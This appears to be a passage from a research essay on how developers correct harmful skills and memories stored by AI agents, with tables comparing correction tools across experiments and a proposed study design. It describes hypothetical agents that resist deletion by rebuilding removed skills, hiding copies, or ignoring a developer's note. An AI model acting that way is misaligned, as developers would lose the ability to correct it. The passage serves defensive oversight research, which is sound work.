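Developers have four well-established tools for correcting files: version history, provenance records, write permissions, and a clean reload, which replaces all of an agent's stored artifacts with a trusted set. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zep, a company that sells memory systems for agents, combines several of these tools in a product. Each version of a skill is permanent and cites the events that support it, and a reviewer can restore an earlier version. The paper's benchmarks measure task success, so they don't show how well the product corrects harmful skills.

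The table gives the likely effect of each tool in the three main experiments, based on how they worked.

| Tool | *SkillJack* | *Layered Mutability* | *OBLIVION* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Could restore the library from before the bad skills, if someone knew the date | Could restore the memory as well as the description | Could remove the rebuilt skill, but old versions might help the agent rebuild it again |
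| Provenance records | Could lead from the deleted records to the skills | Could identify memories the agent saved under the edited description | Could trace the rebuilt skill to its source, if every step left a record |
| Write permissions | Could stop the skills only by limiting the system that writes them | Could stop the agent from saving the memories | Could stop the agent from saving or registering the skill |
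| Clean reload | Would remove the skills, if it included the library | Would restore the original behavior | Would remove the leftovers, if it reached all of them |

Deleted text can remain in version history. *Forget the Lineage* reports that mem0, a widely used memory tool, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table. Investigators may need that copy to work out what went wrong, but the agent shouldn't be able to read it. A clean reload of the software company's skill folder also wouldn't cancel the nightly job, because the operating system keeps that job elsewhere.

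Weights have rough counterparts to some of these tools. A developer can return to an earlier saved version of a model, but this also discards every useful change since then. Write permissions are often stronger for weights, because most agents can't change their own. But behavior stored in weights has no single line that someone can trace and delete. Chalef and colleagues call further training hard to inspect or undo, which is fair, though they have a commercial interest in the claim because they sell the alternative.

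### What deletion costs

*Not All Skills Help* (2026) measured the effects of 103 skills on 15 tasks with GPT-5.1 and found that over 90% of the skills helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Deleting such a skill prevents the harm but also loses the benefit, so narrowing when the agent uses it may work better. Narrowing is less suitable for a serious safety problem, because the skill can still do harm if the agent misjudges when it applies.

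Deleting a bad file can also remove useful work that depended on it. After deletions, MEMOREPAIR produced approved replacements for only 22.4% of the derived artifacts it had marked for repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. The study's task score doesn't measure the resulting loss of competence, because it is a formula that counts missing replacements and outdated files. Leaving a bad file in place therefore automatically scores worse than removing it.

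Shan and colleagues measured mistaken blocks more directly, using 128 harmless tasks that resembled attempts to restore a skill. Agents passed 84.4% of the tasks with no defense, 74.2% with OBLIVION, and 18.8% with a more aggressive combination of deletion and blocking. A clean reload avoids mistaken blocks, but the agent has to work out its saved procedures again, as Voyager did without its library.

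### Rebuilding a skill and resisting its deletion

An agent can rebuild a deleted skill simply because the skill is useful and the material is available. To resist deletion, the agent would have to know that its developer removed the skill on purpose, and then try to keep or restore it anyway.

None of the experiments described here shows whether stored behavior can be found and deleted. In *SkillJack*, the skills remained because nobody deleted them, and in *Layered Mutability*, Tallam chose to keep the memories. OBLIVION's benchmark scores whether a skill returned but doesn't identify the reason. Voyager and the hyperagents regained lost abilities because the same tasks still rewarded those abilities.

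Researchers could separate the two by deleting a skill and varying whether the agent is told the deletion was deliberate and whether the skill still helps with its work.

| What the agent knows | The skill still helps | The skill no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the deletion | Rebuilding it would be ordinary problem-solving | Rebuilding it would suggest a leftover habit |
| The developer deleted it and doesn't want it back | Rebuilding it would be disobedience, perhaps only to finish the task | Rebuilding it would be evidence of resistance |

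The researchers could also announce a deletion in advance and see whether the agent hides a copy. They would need to compare this with how it treats unimportant files, since some agents may back up everything.

The distinction affects what a developer should do next. If the software company's agent keeps rebuilding its shortcut because the tests are slow and unreliable, the staff can repair the tests and leave a note explaining why they removed the shortcut. If the agent ignored the note and hid copies, its developer would have to set stricter limits on where it can write and keep the backups out of its reach.
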